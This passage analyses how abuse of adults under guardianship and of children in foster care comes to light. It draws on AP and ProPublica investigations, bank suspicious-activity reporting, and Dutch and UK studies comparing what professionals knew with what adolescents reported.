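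Reporters also learned how little the courts knew about their own wards. In Ada County, Idaho, a clerk and an AP reporter pulled 12 files that held only the order appointing a guardian. The clerk checked and found that all 12 wards had died. Spokane County, Washington, used interns to check its files, but nine of 13 files picked at random either lacked financial reports or concerned a ward who had died. A court commissioner in Phoenix received information on 60 guardianships a day and audited 12 cases a year.

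The series described individual thefts too, but people other than the reporters had usually found them. In San Diego, judges had routinely approved a lawyer's annual accountings, and a friend of the ward became suspicious only after the ward's death. A court convicted the lawyer in 1983 of theft and perjury involving hundreds of thousands of dollars. In Pittsburgh, a state hospital complained that nobody was paying for a ward's care, and the court learned that an attorney had been misappropriating the ward's Social Security cheques for a decade. In Chicago, a social worker found an 83-year-old woman malnourished and lying in a wet bed.

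These cases support the claim that outsiders find abuse that courts miss, though the AP did not count who first reported the abuse. Its reporters also found that California's court system did catch abuse. The state paid investigators to visit wards and examiners to audit the money, and they had caught some conservators using wards' money to start businesses and some physically abusing wards.

### What changed after 1987

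A House subcommittee held a hearing, and its chairman, Claude Pepper, drafted a bill that would have required that old people facing guardianship have lawyers and that their guardians be checked periodically. States that didn't comply would have risked losing federal highway money. By early 1988 at least 13 states were working on changes. Michigan's House had passed a bill requiring lawyers and periodic reviews, and both chambers in Oklahoma had passed bills that included annual reports on wards. Some courts acted without new laws; in Juneau, Alaska, the clerk of the court began using computers to find guardians who were late with their filings and planned to send them all notices.

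The AP was only partly responsible for this. Probate judges had met and drafted a list of reforms the year before, and Pepper's bill drew on recommendations from the American Bar Association. Still, *Guardianship Basics*, a history of guardianship for courts and the public, begins its account of that period of reform with the AP series.

A later survey by AARP and the bar association helps show how much the reforms achieved. The Los Angeles Times' *Guardianships Still Abused, Survey Finds* reports that by 2006 almost all states had laws requiring regular reports on wards' money and care, and courts had become stricter about enforcing them. But more than a third of the 387 respondents said nobody in their courts verified or investigated the reports, and about 40% said nobody visited wards. Several recommendations from a similar survey in 1991 had largely not been carried out.

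So legislators responded mainly to the missing documents, which were easier to address but in a sense the wrong problem. Most states already required accountings in 1987, and courts were failing to collect or read them. One Florida clerk told the AP, "There are only two of us here," and a new filing requirement does little in a courthouse with so few staff.

### A house in Queens

New York still had this problem in 2024. Jake Pearson, a reporter at the non-profit news organisation ProPublica, investigated what happened to New Yorkers who had guardians but no family or friends able to look after them. People in the field call these wards "the unbefriended", and complaints from relatives can't protect them.

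Judith Zbiegniewicz's guardian, the company New York Guardianship Services, placed her in a house in Queens with a partly collapsed roof, rats, bedbugs and frequent heating failures. It took $450 a month from her small income as its fee. She complained regularly to the company's caseworkers and to others, but the company told the court that her living situation was "appropriate".

In March 2024, ProPublica published Pearson's account of how he found Zbiegniewicz. He spent months reading court records and interviewing lawyers and experts, then obtained internal company records and spoke to former employees, who pointed him to her. One of those employees was a social worker in the Philippines, where the company had outsourced some of its work. Her complaints about poor care appeared in the internal records, and she had left after six months because the workload was unmanageable.

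Zbiegniewicz had noticed the problem herself and reported it, without success, and staff knew about it too. The court was supposed to find out through an examiner, usually a lawyer, who reviews the guardian's yearly report. ProPublica found that her file was missing reviews for four years, during which she also faced eviction. One of the examiners on her case said nothing in her finances pointed to improper spending. The examiners had not questioned spending that would have revealed the problems with the house, and they rarely if ever visited wards.

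New York City had 157 examiners for 17,411 wards, or about 111 each, and roughly a dozen judges to check the examiners' work. Examiners earned only a few hundred dollars a year for each case. Guardians had to file their annual accounts by the following May, but examiners had no deadline, so a yearly review could take several years. The guardian company at one point had more than 83 wards per staff member. Guardianship researchers treat anything above 20 as a sign of trouble.

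After the first story appeared, a judge ordered the company to repay Zbiegniewicz $5,400, about a year's fees, because it had provided "minimal services, if any" in that time. She had been its ward for about a decade. ProPublica's story counts as the first alarm, but the information came from former employees and a ward who had been complaining for years.

The company's chief financial officer, Sam Blau, called the reporting misguided and incomplete, but did not answer when Pearson asked what was wrong with it. He said he could not discuss individual clients and that court examiners scrutinised the company's reports.

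### Warnings already in the court files

ProPublica's next major investigation was of Yvonne Murphy, a professional guardian who hired her own home-care company, Beacon Eldercare, to look after her wards. New York law forbids this unless the court finds that nobody else is available. ProPublica went through three years of Beacon's client lists, made available in a lawsuit, and reported in August 2024 that it had found at least 20 cases in which Murphy referred a ward to her own company. She was the ward's guardian in 12 of them and a court-appointed care coordinator in the other eight. Wards paid Beacon $1.5 million over the three years, about a quarter of its income.

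Several people had already raised concerns with judges, as the court files show.

| Date | Who raised the concern | What the judge did |
|---|---|---|
| 2014 | The daughter of a 90-year-old pastor objected, through her lawyer, to Murphy's two roles | Let the arrangement continue, with no record of addressing the conflict |
| Summer 2014 | A member of the pastor's congregation wrote suggesting an investigation of Beacon | No recorded response on the conflict |
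| June 2015 | The examiner for Martin Chorost, a ward with dementia, reported a possible conflict of interest | Ordered a review of his care, which found it appropriate, and left the legal question alone |
| 2015 | A judge in another county, faced with a $20,656 bill from Beacon | Approved it but told Murphy to disclose any pay she received through Beacon in future; payments to Beacon stopped |
| December 2019 | The examiner for Theresa Hastings, a wealthy ward, reported that Murphy had repeatedly failed to comply with the law | Another judge barred Murphy from serving as a guardian in July 2024 |

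A clerk had underlined "conflict of interest" in the 2015 examiner's report and drawn a star beside it. The same judge who had dealt with the pastor's daughter a year earlier went on to appoint Murphy to 11 more guardianships. By the time Chorost died in 2019, Murphy had moved $417,697, more than half his savings, to Beacon.

The last two rows count in favour of the courts. One sentence in a judge's order stopped the payments in that case, and an examiner's review led to Murphy's removal a month before ProPublica published its story. But the review came too late to help Hastings, the ward. Murphy filed her report on Hastings's finances nearly a year and a half after Hastings died, and the judge took several more years to rule. In court records, Murphy denied any wrongdoing.

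### What New York had done by late 2026

In autumn 2024 the courts announced that they were appointing a special counsel and a statewide coordinating judge to oversee reform. ProPublica reported that a committee of judges and lawyers also proposed better pay for examiners and a public guardian's office, at an estimated cost of $72 million for the office. That September, a former ward featured in the series and her husband received nearly $13,000 after a judge ordered her former guardian and landlord to pay for past failures.

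By January 2025, the state attorney general, Letitia James, was investigating about half a dozen guardianship organisations, including New York Guardianship Services, people familiar with the inquiry told ProPublica. ProPublica's *We Found New York's Guardianship System in Shambles* summarised the consequences of the series in February 2026 but gave no result for that investigation, and none seems to have become public since.

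An earlier investigation by the same office is a reason not to expect too much. About a decade before, it found that another guardian organisation, Integral Guardianship Services, had improperly lent its executives hundreds of thousands of dollars. Integral repaid the loans, agreed to reforms and closed a few years later, and hundreds of wards needed new guardians. Some went to New York Guardianship Services, which Blau had helped to found. He had been Integral's director of judicial compliance, and the attorney general's lawsuit had not named him.

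The legislature did less, giving $1 million for a helpline in 2024 when it had been asked for $5 million to deal with wider problems. In December 2025 Assembly members introduced the Good Guardianship Act, which supporters wanted the state to fund at $15 million a year. The New York State Assembly's *New York state good guardianship act* (2025) would pay established non-profit organisations to serve people who have nobody else. It would also stop non-profits from acting as guardians unless they had registered with the attorney general. ProPublica had found that New York Guardianship Services called itself a non-profit but had no such registration.

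The bill's sponsor said it had no opposition. It passed the Senate but not the full legislature before the session ended in June, and supporters plan to try again in 2027, according to the Center for Elder Law & Justice's *2026 End of Legislative Session Summary* (2026). Even if it had become law, it would have done little about late reviews, because it funds guardians rather than examiners and sets no deadline for examiners or judges.

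Legislators did pass a bill to help relatives and friends see wards whose guardians refuse visits. Under the bill, a family member could ask a court for visits and get a hearing within ten days. The New York State Senate's *Senator Palumbo Authored Guardianship Reform Bill Clears Both Chambers* attributes the bill to years of advocacy, so it would be wrong to credit ProPublica with it.

### What reporters add

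Reporters compiled most of what the AP found, and much of what ProPublica found about Murphy, from records already in courthouses. A judge who approves one payment to Beacon sees one ward with one bill and may think the arrangement untidy but harmless. Someone who compares twenty such cases from different files sees what looks like a business. Minnesota's court auditors can make a similar comparison when they sample a conservator's other accounts, but New York's examiners worked case by case.

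Reporters can also go where the ward is. AP reporters attended a 74-year-old woman's hearing in a Florida boarding home. They found the woman, Billie, quick-witted, but she could not name her bank or the last several presidents, and an official declared her incompetent within minutes. Her own lawyer had tried to waive the hearing. The case would have looked fine in the AP's database because the file would have recorded a hearing, a lawyer and a finding.

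Publication matters most at the last two steps, when somebody in authority has to believe a report and act on it. An official risks very little by ignoring a ward's letter but can be embarrassed by ignoring a published story. Zbiegniewicz's complaints to caseworkers and others produced nothing, but the published story led to a repayment order. The Des Moines Register's reporting similarly helped bring officials to the bunkhouse in Iowa.

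### What reporters miss

All of this reporting depends on access to records. Colorado's public guardian's office refused to release much beyond the ages of clients who had died. Colorado Politics' *A new day?* (2026) reported that more than two dozen of the office's first 80 clients died in its first three years. Some were in their 20s or 30s, but most were old and very ill. Without the files, outsiders can't tell whether neglect contributed. Seven former guardians asked the governor for an audit in 2024, and one said the reply was a form letter. Reporters covering AI systems often face a similar barrier, because companies hold the records.

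Few news organisations can do this work. The AP put 67 people on its survey for a year and looked at about 2,200 cases, at a time when an estimated 300,000 to 400,000 elderly Americans had guardians. Most probate courts will never have a reporter ask for a file, and the reporters who do ask eventually move on to other subjects. *Jake Pearson*, the reporter's ProPublica staff page, lists a 2026 series on online sports betting as his more recent work. In 2005 the Los Angeles Times published a four-part series on conservators, which found that California's court investigators, whom a judge had praised warmly to the AP, were sometimes months or years behind on their visits. Ten years later the Las Vegas Review-Journal's *Guardianship problems are widely reported but seldom fixed* listed newspapers in four states that had repeated the AP's findings.

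Editors also prefer striking cases. They will cover rats and a collapsed roof, but usually not a guardian who never arranges a dental appointment, even if far more wards suffer from the second kind of neglect. Officials can fairly complain that the cases in the news are unrepresentative. Some judges told the AP that abuse was rare and the system otherwise ran well. William Nast, a lawyer for a Pennsylvania legislative commission, said that "even with the scoundrels, the system works remarkably well".

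Nast may have been right about most guardians, and the AP wrote that most were dedicated and caring. Bad publicity can also discourage people from taking a job that courts already struggle to fill. But the AP's main figures came from a random sample, so reporters' interest in scandal can't explain them. Accountings were missing or incomplete in almost half the files, so the judges had little basis for saying that abuse was rare.

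## Banks: suspicious activity reports and guardians

Even when a guardian files nothing with the court, the ward's bank has a record of every payment from the account. Bank staff can read that record without waiting for the guardian to hand it over, whereas Minnesota's auditors have to wait. American banks and other financial firms now send the federal government well over 100,000 reports a year about suspected exploitation of older people. But nobody has published how many of these reports concern guardians, and the law bars most of the people who know the ward from seeing them.

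### How a bank notices

Bank staff catch some thefts at the counter. In The Spokesman-Review's *A lifetime of savings lost*, Erik Fuhr, a branch manager in Pennsylvania, said that when a customer asks for a large cash withdrawal, tellers ask casual questions, such as whether the customer is going away for the weekend, and check whether the withdrawal fits the account's history. One elderly customer wanted to withdraw $8,000, most of the money in the account. The customer seemed uneasy and said the money was for a fence, but could not provide an invoice.

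It helps if bank staff know the customer. WUSF's *Banks are becoming bulwarks against scams for vulnerable seniors* (2026) describes a 76-year-old woman in Rhode Island who asked for $70,000 in cash because a caller posing as an investigator had frightened her. The teller messaged the branch manager, who had known the woman for years. The manager took her into an office to talk, and she kept her money.

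Banks also use software to flag payments that don't fit a customer's past behaviour. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a federal regulator, describes some typical patterns in *Suspicious Activity Reports on Elder Financial Exploitation* (2019). In one example, credit union staff notice frequent large withdrawals at cash machines and a stranger cashing large cheques. They phone the account holder, who knows nothing about the transactions and says the stranger is one of her carers.

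In another example, a daughter tells the bank that her brother, who has power of attorney, is exploiting their mother. The bank finds card payments at casinos and liquor stores that the mother had never used before, and reports the son to Adult Protective Services. The agency would record the report as coming from a bank, even though the daughter had alerted the bank. Counting reports by sender would therefore credit banks with detecting some abuse that relatives found.

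Tellers may be getting fewer chances to notice abuse. The Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), the part of the US Treasury that collects banks' reports, found that thieves increasingly avoid bank staff by using cash machines and online transfers. FinCEN's *Elder Financial Exploitation* (2024) noted that staff who did meet the victim sometimes noticed nervousness, odd conversations with the companion or the victim's physical appearance. A guardian who banks from his phone never has to bring the ward to a branch, where staff could notice such signs.

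### Who may read a suspicious activity report

A bank must file a suspicious activity report with FinCEN when it suspects a crime and the transactions add up to at least $5,000. It may also report smaller sums. The electronic form has had a box for elder financial exploitation since April 2013, and the bank also describes what happened in its own words. In the earlier example, Ruth's nephew would pass the threshold with his fifth $1,200 withdrawal, if someone at the bank suspected him and added the withdrawals together.

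According to the CFPB, generally only law enforcement and financial regulators may know that the report exists. This secrecy keeps a suspect from finding out and hiding the money, but it also stops the bank from telling Ruth's niece about the report. The probate judge who appointed the nephew would not normally see it either.

Even the police may not see a bank's report. Many forces have no direct access to FinCEN's database and have to ask a state or regional contact, and they get no notice when a bank files a report. Financial firms filed more than 4.1 million reports of all kinds in 2025, or over 11,000 a day, according to Forvis Mazars' *Suspicious Activity Report (SAR) Filings Hit Record in 2025* (2026). A report about a guardian may therefore sit unread until an investigator who already suspects the guardian searches for it by name.

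The secrecy rule covers the suspicious activity report but not the facts behind it. The bank can phone Adult Protective Services and describe the withdrawals, as long as it doesn't mention the report, and a court can order the bank to produce the account statements. For a ward, the phone call probably matters more than the federal report, because Adult Protective Services can send someone to see her.

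### What two federal studies found

The CFPB counted the elder exploitation reports that firms filed between April 2013 and December 2017. Its staff also read a random sample of 1,051 of them to find out who the suspects were and whom the firm had told. FinCEN's later study covers reports filed in the year beginning 15 June 2022.

| | CFPB | FinCEN |
|---|---|---|
| Reports | 63,500 in 2017 | 155,415 in one year |
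| Money involved, including failed attempts | $1.7 billion in 2017 | About $27 billion |
| Share naming a fiduciary as suspect | About 7% | Not given |
| Share saying the firm had told another authority | 28% | Not given |

The two sums are not comparable. The CFPB left out the largest 1% of reports, many of which described things like a fake cheque for millions of dollars. FinCEN doesn't describe a similar exclusion, and warns that its total may count some money twice.

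A fiduciary is someone with a legal duty to manage another person's money for that person's benefit. The CFPB's 7% includes guardians, trustees, people with power of attorney and people who manage government benefits for others, but the CFPB didn't count guardians separately. If the share in 2017 was the same as in the whole sample, firms filed about 4,400 reports on fiduciaries that year. Guardians may have been a small minority of those fiduciaries.

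The average loss was $83,600 when the suspect was a fiduciary, compared with $17,000 when the suspect was a stranger. But the fiduciary average is based on at most about 70 reports, and half the victims for whom the CFPB could calculate a loss had lost $33,800 or less.

In reports filed by banks and credit unions, two-thirds of the suspects were people the victim knew. Money transfer companies mostly reported scams by strangers, and only 2% of the suspects in their reports were people the victim knew. Slightly more than half of the bank and credit union reports mentioned telling a government body other than FinCEN, compared with 1% of the money transfer reports. Across all firms, 23% of reports mentioned telling Adult Protective Services and 7% mentioned telling the police. Some firms may have contacted an authority without mentioning it in the report, so the true figures may be higher.

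In the CFPB's figures, suspicious activity lasted 158 days on average when the report said the customer had diminished capacity or was under guardianship. A court usually waits more than a year for a guardian's first annual accounting. But the 158-day average excludes thefts that banks never notice, so it makes banks look faster than they are.

Banks also miss most exploitation. The CFPB estimated that the 2017 reports covered less than 2% of actual incidents. Its count of reports included scams by strangers, but its estimate of incidents came from a survey that covered only exploitation by relatives and carers, so the share of that exploitation that firms report must be even lower.

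By 2022–23, FinCEN found, about 80% of the reports concerned scams by strangers and 20%, or roughly 31,000 reports, concerned theft by someone the victim trusted. Adult children were the suspects in nearly 40% of these thefts, followed by professional carers. FinCEN cautions that these figures don't show that scams are more common, because firms may detect theft by trusted people less often. Two banks filed a third of all the reports. They may just be very large, but the chance of anyone noticing a theft could also depend on which bank the ward uses.

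Newer figures add little about guardians. CFPB's *Suspicious Activity Reports on Elder Financial Exploitation* (2021) counted 62,014 reports in 2020, slightly fewer than in 2017. The big increase came later, and FinCEN was receiving almost 16,000 a month between June 2023 and January 2024. Its most recent analysis, described in TechRadar's *US Treasury wants banks to be better at filing cyber scam reports*, dealt with cryptocurrency scams. About 30% of the 33,904 reports it covered involved the exploitation of older people.

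### A guardian is allowed to move the money

If a carer cashes a stolen cheque, the bank can ask the customer and learn that the carer had no right to the money. A guardian of the property, however, has a court order that entitles him to withdraw money, pay bills and close accounts. If staff at Ruth's bank wondered about the monthly $1,200, they would phone the number on file, which is her nephew's, and he would say the money was for the roof.

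Monitoring software has a similar problem, because unusual payments are normal in the first months of a guardianship. A new guardian often has good reasons to change how an account is used, for instance by selling the ward's house and paying a nursing home $9,000 a month. The guardian can also open a new account, which has no earlier payments to compare with.

In Michigan, a court appointed a woman as guardian of her father, who was in a care home. The Michigan Department of Attorney General's *Attorney General Nessel Charges Former Guardian with Embezzlement* (2023) alleges that she then opened a checking account for him, listing herself as guardian, to receive his Social Security income. An honest guardian might do the same, so the bank would have had no reason to object when she opened the account.

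Banks can still spot some thefts. A 90-year-old in a nursing home is unlikely to be withdrawing cash at a casino, and a bank should ask questions when a guardian writes himself large cheques from her account. But an investigator would need records from both the bank and the court. The bank doesn't have the inventory or the care plan that the guardian filed, and may not know whether a judge approved his fees. The court has those documents but may never have seen the real bank statements.

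Truthdig's *In Some Cases of Elder Abuse, Banks Facilitated Financial Exploitation* argues that some banks have contributed to exploitation rather than just failing to notice it. One of its examples is a Nevada ward called Olvera, who had a trust at Wells Fargo. His daughter first sensed that something was wrong when the guardians would not let the family stay at his house, although it had two guest bedrooms. She and her father later became suspicious of the guardian and the people he had assigned to the case. A bank employee looking at the trust account would not have known that the guardians had refused to let the family stay.

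### No documented prosecution that began with a bank

No bank is known to have raised the first alarm in any of the guardianship cases described so far, or in further cases from Michigan, Colorado and elsewhere. However, the person who tipped off the detective in Missouri could have worked at a bank, and the source of the alarm about Ayudando is unknown.

The Michigan case involved a woman who was guardian or conservator for a number of vulnerable adults between 2017 and 2019. Adult Protective Services reported her to the state police in 2019, according to the Michigan Department of Attorney General, and the police investigated. The state charged her with embezzling more than $20,000 from ten people, and a jury convicted her (Michigan Department of Attorney General, *Jury Convicts Scottville Woman on 11 Counts for Embezzlement*, 2023). It is unknown who noticed the thefts. A bank could have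 alerted Adult Protective Services, but there is no evidence that one did.

More often, bank records are used later, as proof. Pogach and Wood describe a court-appointed fiduciary who spent 12 years making interest-free loans of his client's money to himself, his friends and his business ventures. A lawyer appointed to represent the client uncovered this by subpoenaing years of bank records, and won a judgment of more than $300,000. In a Colorado case reported by The Colorado Sun, the investigation of a conservator took more than three years and involved thousands of pages of bank statements. The conservator faced 16 counts of theft, pleaded guilty to one and received probation.

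A recent Pennsylvania case involves a power of attorney, which gives someone similar control over money without a court's involvement. Police accuse a man of taking more than $118,000 from a relative, starting as early as July 2020, and spending it on things including cable television and mail-order steaks. CBS News' *Pennsylvania man stole more than $118,000 from relative, officials say* reports that the investigation began when the victim's grandson contacted the police. If the accusation is true, the payments had been going through a bank for years by then.

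Banks may still start some of these prosecutions. The confidentiality rule would hide many such cases, because a prosecutor can't announce that a suspicious activity report led to the arrest. But Teaster and colleagues have no heading for banks in their account of how courts learn of abuse. For now, the claim that banks detect abuse by guardians rests on banks' reports of elder exploitation in general.

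### Reporting a suspicion and stopping the payment

Federal agencies have repeatedly asked banks to do more than file suspicious activity reports with FinCEN. The CFPB advised them to report suspected exploitation to local, state and federal authorities, according to American Banker's *CFPB urges financial institutions to report elder fraud cases*. In 2024 FinCEN recommended that banks also refer victims for help. Fear of a lawsuit from the customer or the accused relative was one obstacle for staff.

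The federal Senior Safe Act of 2018 addresses this fear. It protects banks and their trained staff from liability when they report suspected exploitation of someone aged 65 or over to an authority such as Adult Protective Services, provided they act in good faith and with reasonable care. The law doesn't require anyone to report, and it doesn't cover reports about younger wards, such as a 40-year-old with a brain injury. The CFPB's sample of suspicious activity reports ended in 2017, so it can't show whether banks have contacted the authorities more often since the law passed.

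A report to the authorities may come too late to save the money. GAO's *Elder Justice* (2020) says that victims rarely recover what guardians, relatives or strangers take from them. In the Spokesman-Review's main case, a carer admitted charges over the theft of a 101-year-old woman's savings. The court ordered the carer to repay $100,000 at $250 a month, which would take more than 33 years, and the victim died within a month of the sentence.

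Stopping a payment before it leaves the account would avoid this problem. More than half of US states let financial professionals pause a suspicious payment from an older client's account (The Daily Upside, *Can Advisors Do More to Combat Elder Financial Abuse?*). Bankers want a single national rule. Chantelle Smith, a consultant to the Justice Department, told bankers that they don't have to prove exploitation and "just have to interrupt it" (Garriott, 2026, *Fraud Watch*).

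It is harder for a bank to stop a dishonest guardian than a scam. The woman in Rhode Island changed her mind after somebody talked to her, but a dishonest guardian will insist on the payment and produce his court order. The bank may then have to release the money when the hold expires, unless another authority steps in. A mistaken hold also hurts the ward if it delays payment of her nursing home fees. State lawmakers have to weigh the protection that holds provide against customers' right to use their own money, and a ward depends on someone else to use hers.

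The lawyers Gilfix and Gicqueau point out in *How AI Fraud Alerts May Raise Banks' Elder Exploitation Risk* that a fraud alert can become evidence of what a bank knew before it released a payment. This gives banks a reason to act on alerts, though it could also tempt some to generate fewer.

A guardian can also spread transactions over several banks, so that no single bank sees them all. Pape (2026) reported in *Banks can share fraud data in real time, Fincen says* that FinCEN clarified in June 2026 what fraud data banks may share with each other in real time. Sharing would help a bank follow money from Ruth's account into her nephew's, but the bank still wouldn't know whether he had a roofer to pay.

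### Trusted contacts and statements sent to the court

Since 2018, the US brokerage industry's own regulator has required firms to ask individual customers for a trusted contact, someone the firm can call if it suspects exploitation. The customer may decline, and the contact has no power over the account. The rule doesn't apply to ordinary bank accounts, but banks can offer something similar.

If Ruth's account had a trusted contact, the bank could phone someone other than her nephew. But Ruth would have had to choose that person while she still had the capacity, and she might well have chosen the nephew. If he opened a new account for her after becoming her guardian, he would presumably name the contact himself. Wards with no relatives or friends have nobody to name.

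Banks could also send statements directly to the court, so that the guardian can't alter them. A court that saw the real balances could have caught the North Carolina attorney and Ayudando. At least one local court programme already gets information from financial institutions.

The court would still need someone to read the statements, and New York City's examiners already struggle to review what they receive. A bank can send statements only for accounts it knows belong to the ward, so a hidden account at another bank could go unnoticed. A genuine statement shows only that money left Ruth's account, so an auditor would still need the roofer's invoice.

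These measures all concern money, so like court audits, they reveal little about neglect. A guardian's on-time payments to a nursing home look the same whether or not the staff feed the ward properly. Banks can do even less for foster children, who are often too young to have significant savings. The agency pays the foster parent, whose account shows ordinary household spending whether or not the child is safe.

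## Foster care: falsified visits and what children report when asked

A child welfare agency has no bank records to check, so it relies on its caseworkers' visits to foster children, and judges rely on the caseworkers' written reports. In one Florida case, officials said the caseworker's account was false.

### A girl missing for 15 months

Rilya Wilson was four years old when she disappeared from her foster home in Miami in January 2001. Florida's child welfare agency, the Department of Children and Families, did not notice for 15 months. After the news came out in April 2002, Governor Jeb Bush appointed a four-member panel to find out how the agency had lost track of her. One caretaker said that a woman claiming to be a social worker had come to the door and taken the girl away for neurological tests (UPI, 2002). According to CNN (2002), police were treating the case as a possible homicide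 by early May, and the agency called its performance abysmal.

Officials said the caseworker had falsified reports to a juvenile judge about Rilya's well-being. Reviews are due at least every six months, so at least two should have taken place while she was missing. A judge who reads that a child is doing well has no reason to ask to see her.

The panel called the caseworker's "utter dereliction of duty" a central fact of the case, according to Youth Today's *News Briefs*. The panel also blamed the agency, the state legislature and the foster parents. Bandell reported for the Associated Press that the day after the panel released its draft, the agency agreed to begin carrying out dozens of the recommendations.

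The agency seems to have had no second source of information on Rilya. The caretaker said the agency had taken the girl, while the agency believed she was still in the home. She was four, too young for compulsory school, so no teacher had to mark her absent.

A supervisor could easily have checked the caseworker's reports by phoning the home and asking to speak to Rilya. But such a call would be little help to a child who is at home and being abused, because she would be answering on her foster parent's phone.

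### What Dutch professionals knew and what adolescents reported

A caseworker who makes every visit and writes honest reports may still not learn that a child is being abused. Asking the children themselves is one way to measure how much abuse professionals miss, because it doesn't rely on cases already detected.

Euser, Alink and colleagues used two sources in *The Prevalence of Child Sexual Abuse in Out-of-Home Care* to count sexual abuse of Dutch children in care during 2010. They first asked 264 professionals, such as youth care workers but not foster parents, about the children they had worked with that year. The professionals were to describe every child they suspected had been abused while in care, including cases that nobody had reported. Trained coders then decided which descriptions amounted to sexual abuse. Among the 6,281 children the professionals had worked with, the coders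 counted 21 victims, seven in foster care and 14 in residential care.

The researchers also drew a random sample of adolescents who had been in care in 2010, when they were between 12 and 17. A research assistant visited each of the 329 adolescents in the final sample with a laptop, on which they filled in an anonymous questionnaire. It had 24 questions about specific sexual experiences, mixed in with questions about bullying and other unpleasant incidents.

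| Sexual abuse in 2010, victims per 1,000 | Foster care | Residential care |
|---|---|---|
| Known to professionals, all ages | 2.0 | 5.0 |
| Known to professionals, aged 12 and over | 4.6 | 5.4 |
| Reported by adolescents, all 24 questions | 168 | 280 |
| Reported by adolescents, four questions shared with a national survey | 55 | 194 |

Across all the adolescents, including those who had been in both kinds of care, the rate was 248 per 1,000. The paper's abstract gives it as 58, but that appears to be an error, since 58 is the paper's figure for Dutch adolescents in general.

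Euser and her co-authors say that sector organisations and managers were reluctant at first, which delayed their survey, but 79 of the 82 locations eventually took part. DutchNews' *Sexual abuse in child care system ‘shocking’* (2012) describes what seems to be the same research, which Leiden University carried out for a commission investigating sexual abuse in government-run homes. Citing the newspaper de Volkskrant, it says that an organisation called Child Care Nederland was advising care workers not to cooperate, which Euser and her co-authors don't mention.

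### How much of the gap is abuse that professionals missed

The adolescents' rate was 84 times the professionals' rate in foster care and 56 times in residential care. The professionals were reporting on children of all ages, and about two-thirds of the children they saw in foster care were under 12, so the first ratio does not mean that professionals hear of one case in 84. Counting only children aged 12 and over gives ratios of 37 and 52.

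The questions differed too. Some of the 24 covered things a youth worker might not think to report, such as someone showing a teenager pornography. On the four questions from the national survey, the ratios fall to about 12 in foster care and 36 in residential care. Those four may be too few to compare fairly, since the professionals could report any kind of sexual abuse, so a fair ratio for foster care is probably between 12 and 37.

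Even that range is more precise than the data allow. The professionals' rate for foster children aged 12 and over is based on about five children. If the professionals had known of two or three more, the ratio would have dropped by around a third.

Other differences push the ratio in both directions:

- The coders left out consensual acts between two people under 21, and the questionnaire may have picked some of these up.
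- A professional may have known a child for only part of the year, while the child was reporting on all of her time in care that year.
- Only 51% of the invited adolescents took part. Abused teenagers may have found the subject too painful, or teenagers with nothing to report may not have bothered.
- The researchers had to ask legal guardians for permission and told foster parents about the study, and adolescents in foster care answered the questions in the foster home. Some of those with most to report may have said nothing, or never had the chance.

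I therefore read the table as showing that professionals missed most of the sexual abuse that adolescents described, though nobody can say exactly how much.

 The gap with official files must be wider still, because the professionals' 21 cases included suspicions that nobody had passed on.

Much of the abuse the adolescents described was committed by people other than the adults in charge. Of those in residential care who were willing to describe the perpetrator, 57% named another resident and 13% a member of staff. In foster care, 27% named a foster parent or another adult in the foster family. The study is therefore better evidence of how little of this abuse care workers see than of how often carers abuse their power.

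On the four shared questions, the rate among foster children (55 per 1,000) was no higher than in a matched sample of Dutch adolescents (74), so these figures don't show that foster care is more dangerous than living at home. The rate in residential care was clearly higher, at 194. When the same team asked the same adolescents about physical abuse, 164 per 1,000 in foster care and 304 in residential care reported it, compared with 95 in the general population.

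The two sources also differ on where abuse is more common. For children aged 12 and over, the professionals' figures were almost the same for foster and residential care, while adolescents reported significantly more sexual abuse in residential care. A ministry relying only on professionals could have failed to prioritize residential care for inspection.

A later Dutch inquiry, led by Micha de Winter, looked at past violence in youth care. Defence for Children reports that only one in four of the people the inquiry surveyed had never experienced physical or psychological violence there. This category is much broader than abuse, and people with bad memories may have been more willing to answer.

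### Allegations in the United Kingdom

In *Keeping children safe*, Biehal, Cusworth and colleagues (2014) used official files instead. They asked all 211 local authorities in the UK how many allegations against foster carers and residential staff had reached the investigating senior officials between 2009 and 2012, and 156 replied. The count excludes abuse by other children, abuse away from the placement, and anything local staff judged too minor to pass on.

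| Per 100 children in care, each year | Foster care | Residential care |
|---|---|---|
| Allegations | 3.4 to 3.8 | 9.6 to 11.9 |
| Confirmed | 0.8 to 0.9 | 2.2 to 2.6 |
| Share of allegations confirmed | 22–23% | 21–23% |

The researchers estimated 450 to 550 confirmed cases of abuse a year in foster care across the UK, and 250 to 300 in residential care. They concluded that most children in care are safe from the adults looking after them, but that their figures probably understate the abuse.

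In 85 authorities that gave more detail about foster care, investigators confirmed 26% of allegations, found 30% to be unfounded, and could not prove or disprove 43%. If even one in five of the unresolved allegations was true, the number of real cases would be about a third higher than the number confirmed.

Sexual abuse made up 11% of the confirmed foster care cases that the researchers followed up, which implies a little under one confirmed case per 1,000 foster children a year. The Dutch professionals knew of 2.0 per 1,000, including suspected cases and abuse by anyone. These official and professional figures are roughly the same size, despite coming from two countries with different methods, and both are far below what adolescents reported on a laptop.

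The follow-up covered 111 confirmed cases. Schools, neighbours and relatives had raised concerns in some of them, and the authorities had not always acted. Of the foster carers involved, 43% had faced an earlier allegation. Some children described persistent sexual or emotional abuse only after they had left the home. Social workers had sometimes missed warning signs because a child seemed settled in a long-term placement. A settled child may well get fewer visits, since busy social workers go first to placements that look likely to break down.

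These cases suggest that outsiders can succeed at the first step but the system can fail at the third. A neighbour noticed a problem and reported it, but someone in an office did not believe her enough to check.

### The federal rate in the United States

The American government measures maltreatment in foster care by the number of days spent there rather than the number of children. A child who spends three weeks in care has less time to be harmed there than one who stays all year, so a rate per child would make a state with many short stays look safer than it is. According to CFRC, a research centre at the University of Illinois, Illinois calculates its version by dividing the number of substantiated reports of maltreatment that occurred in care during the year by the total days children spent in care, then multiplying by 100,000. The calculation leaves out stays of less than eight days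 and young people aged 18 and over.

ACF's *CFSR Round 4 Statewide Data Indicators Workbook* (2026) gives the national rate as 9.07 victimisations per 100,000 days, a fixed benchmark from the financial years 2019 and 2020. The latest state data, for 2023, add up to 10,865 victimisations in about 116.6 million days, or 9.3 per 100,000. That total excludes Arkansas, Pennsylvania and Puerto Rico because their data were not good enough.

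At the American rate of 9.3 victimisations per 100,000 days in care, 1,000 children in care for all of 2023 would accumulate 365,000 days and about 34 victimisations. The UK figures work out at eight or nine confirmed cases per 1,000 foster children and 22 to 26 per 1,000 children in residential care. This difference doesn't show that American foster homes are more dangerous, because the American rate combines both kinds of care, can count the same child twice, and includes neglect or abuse by anyone.

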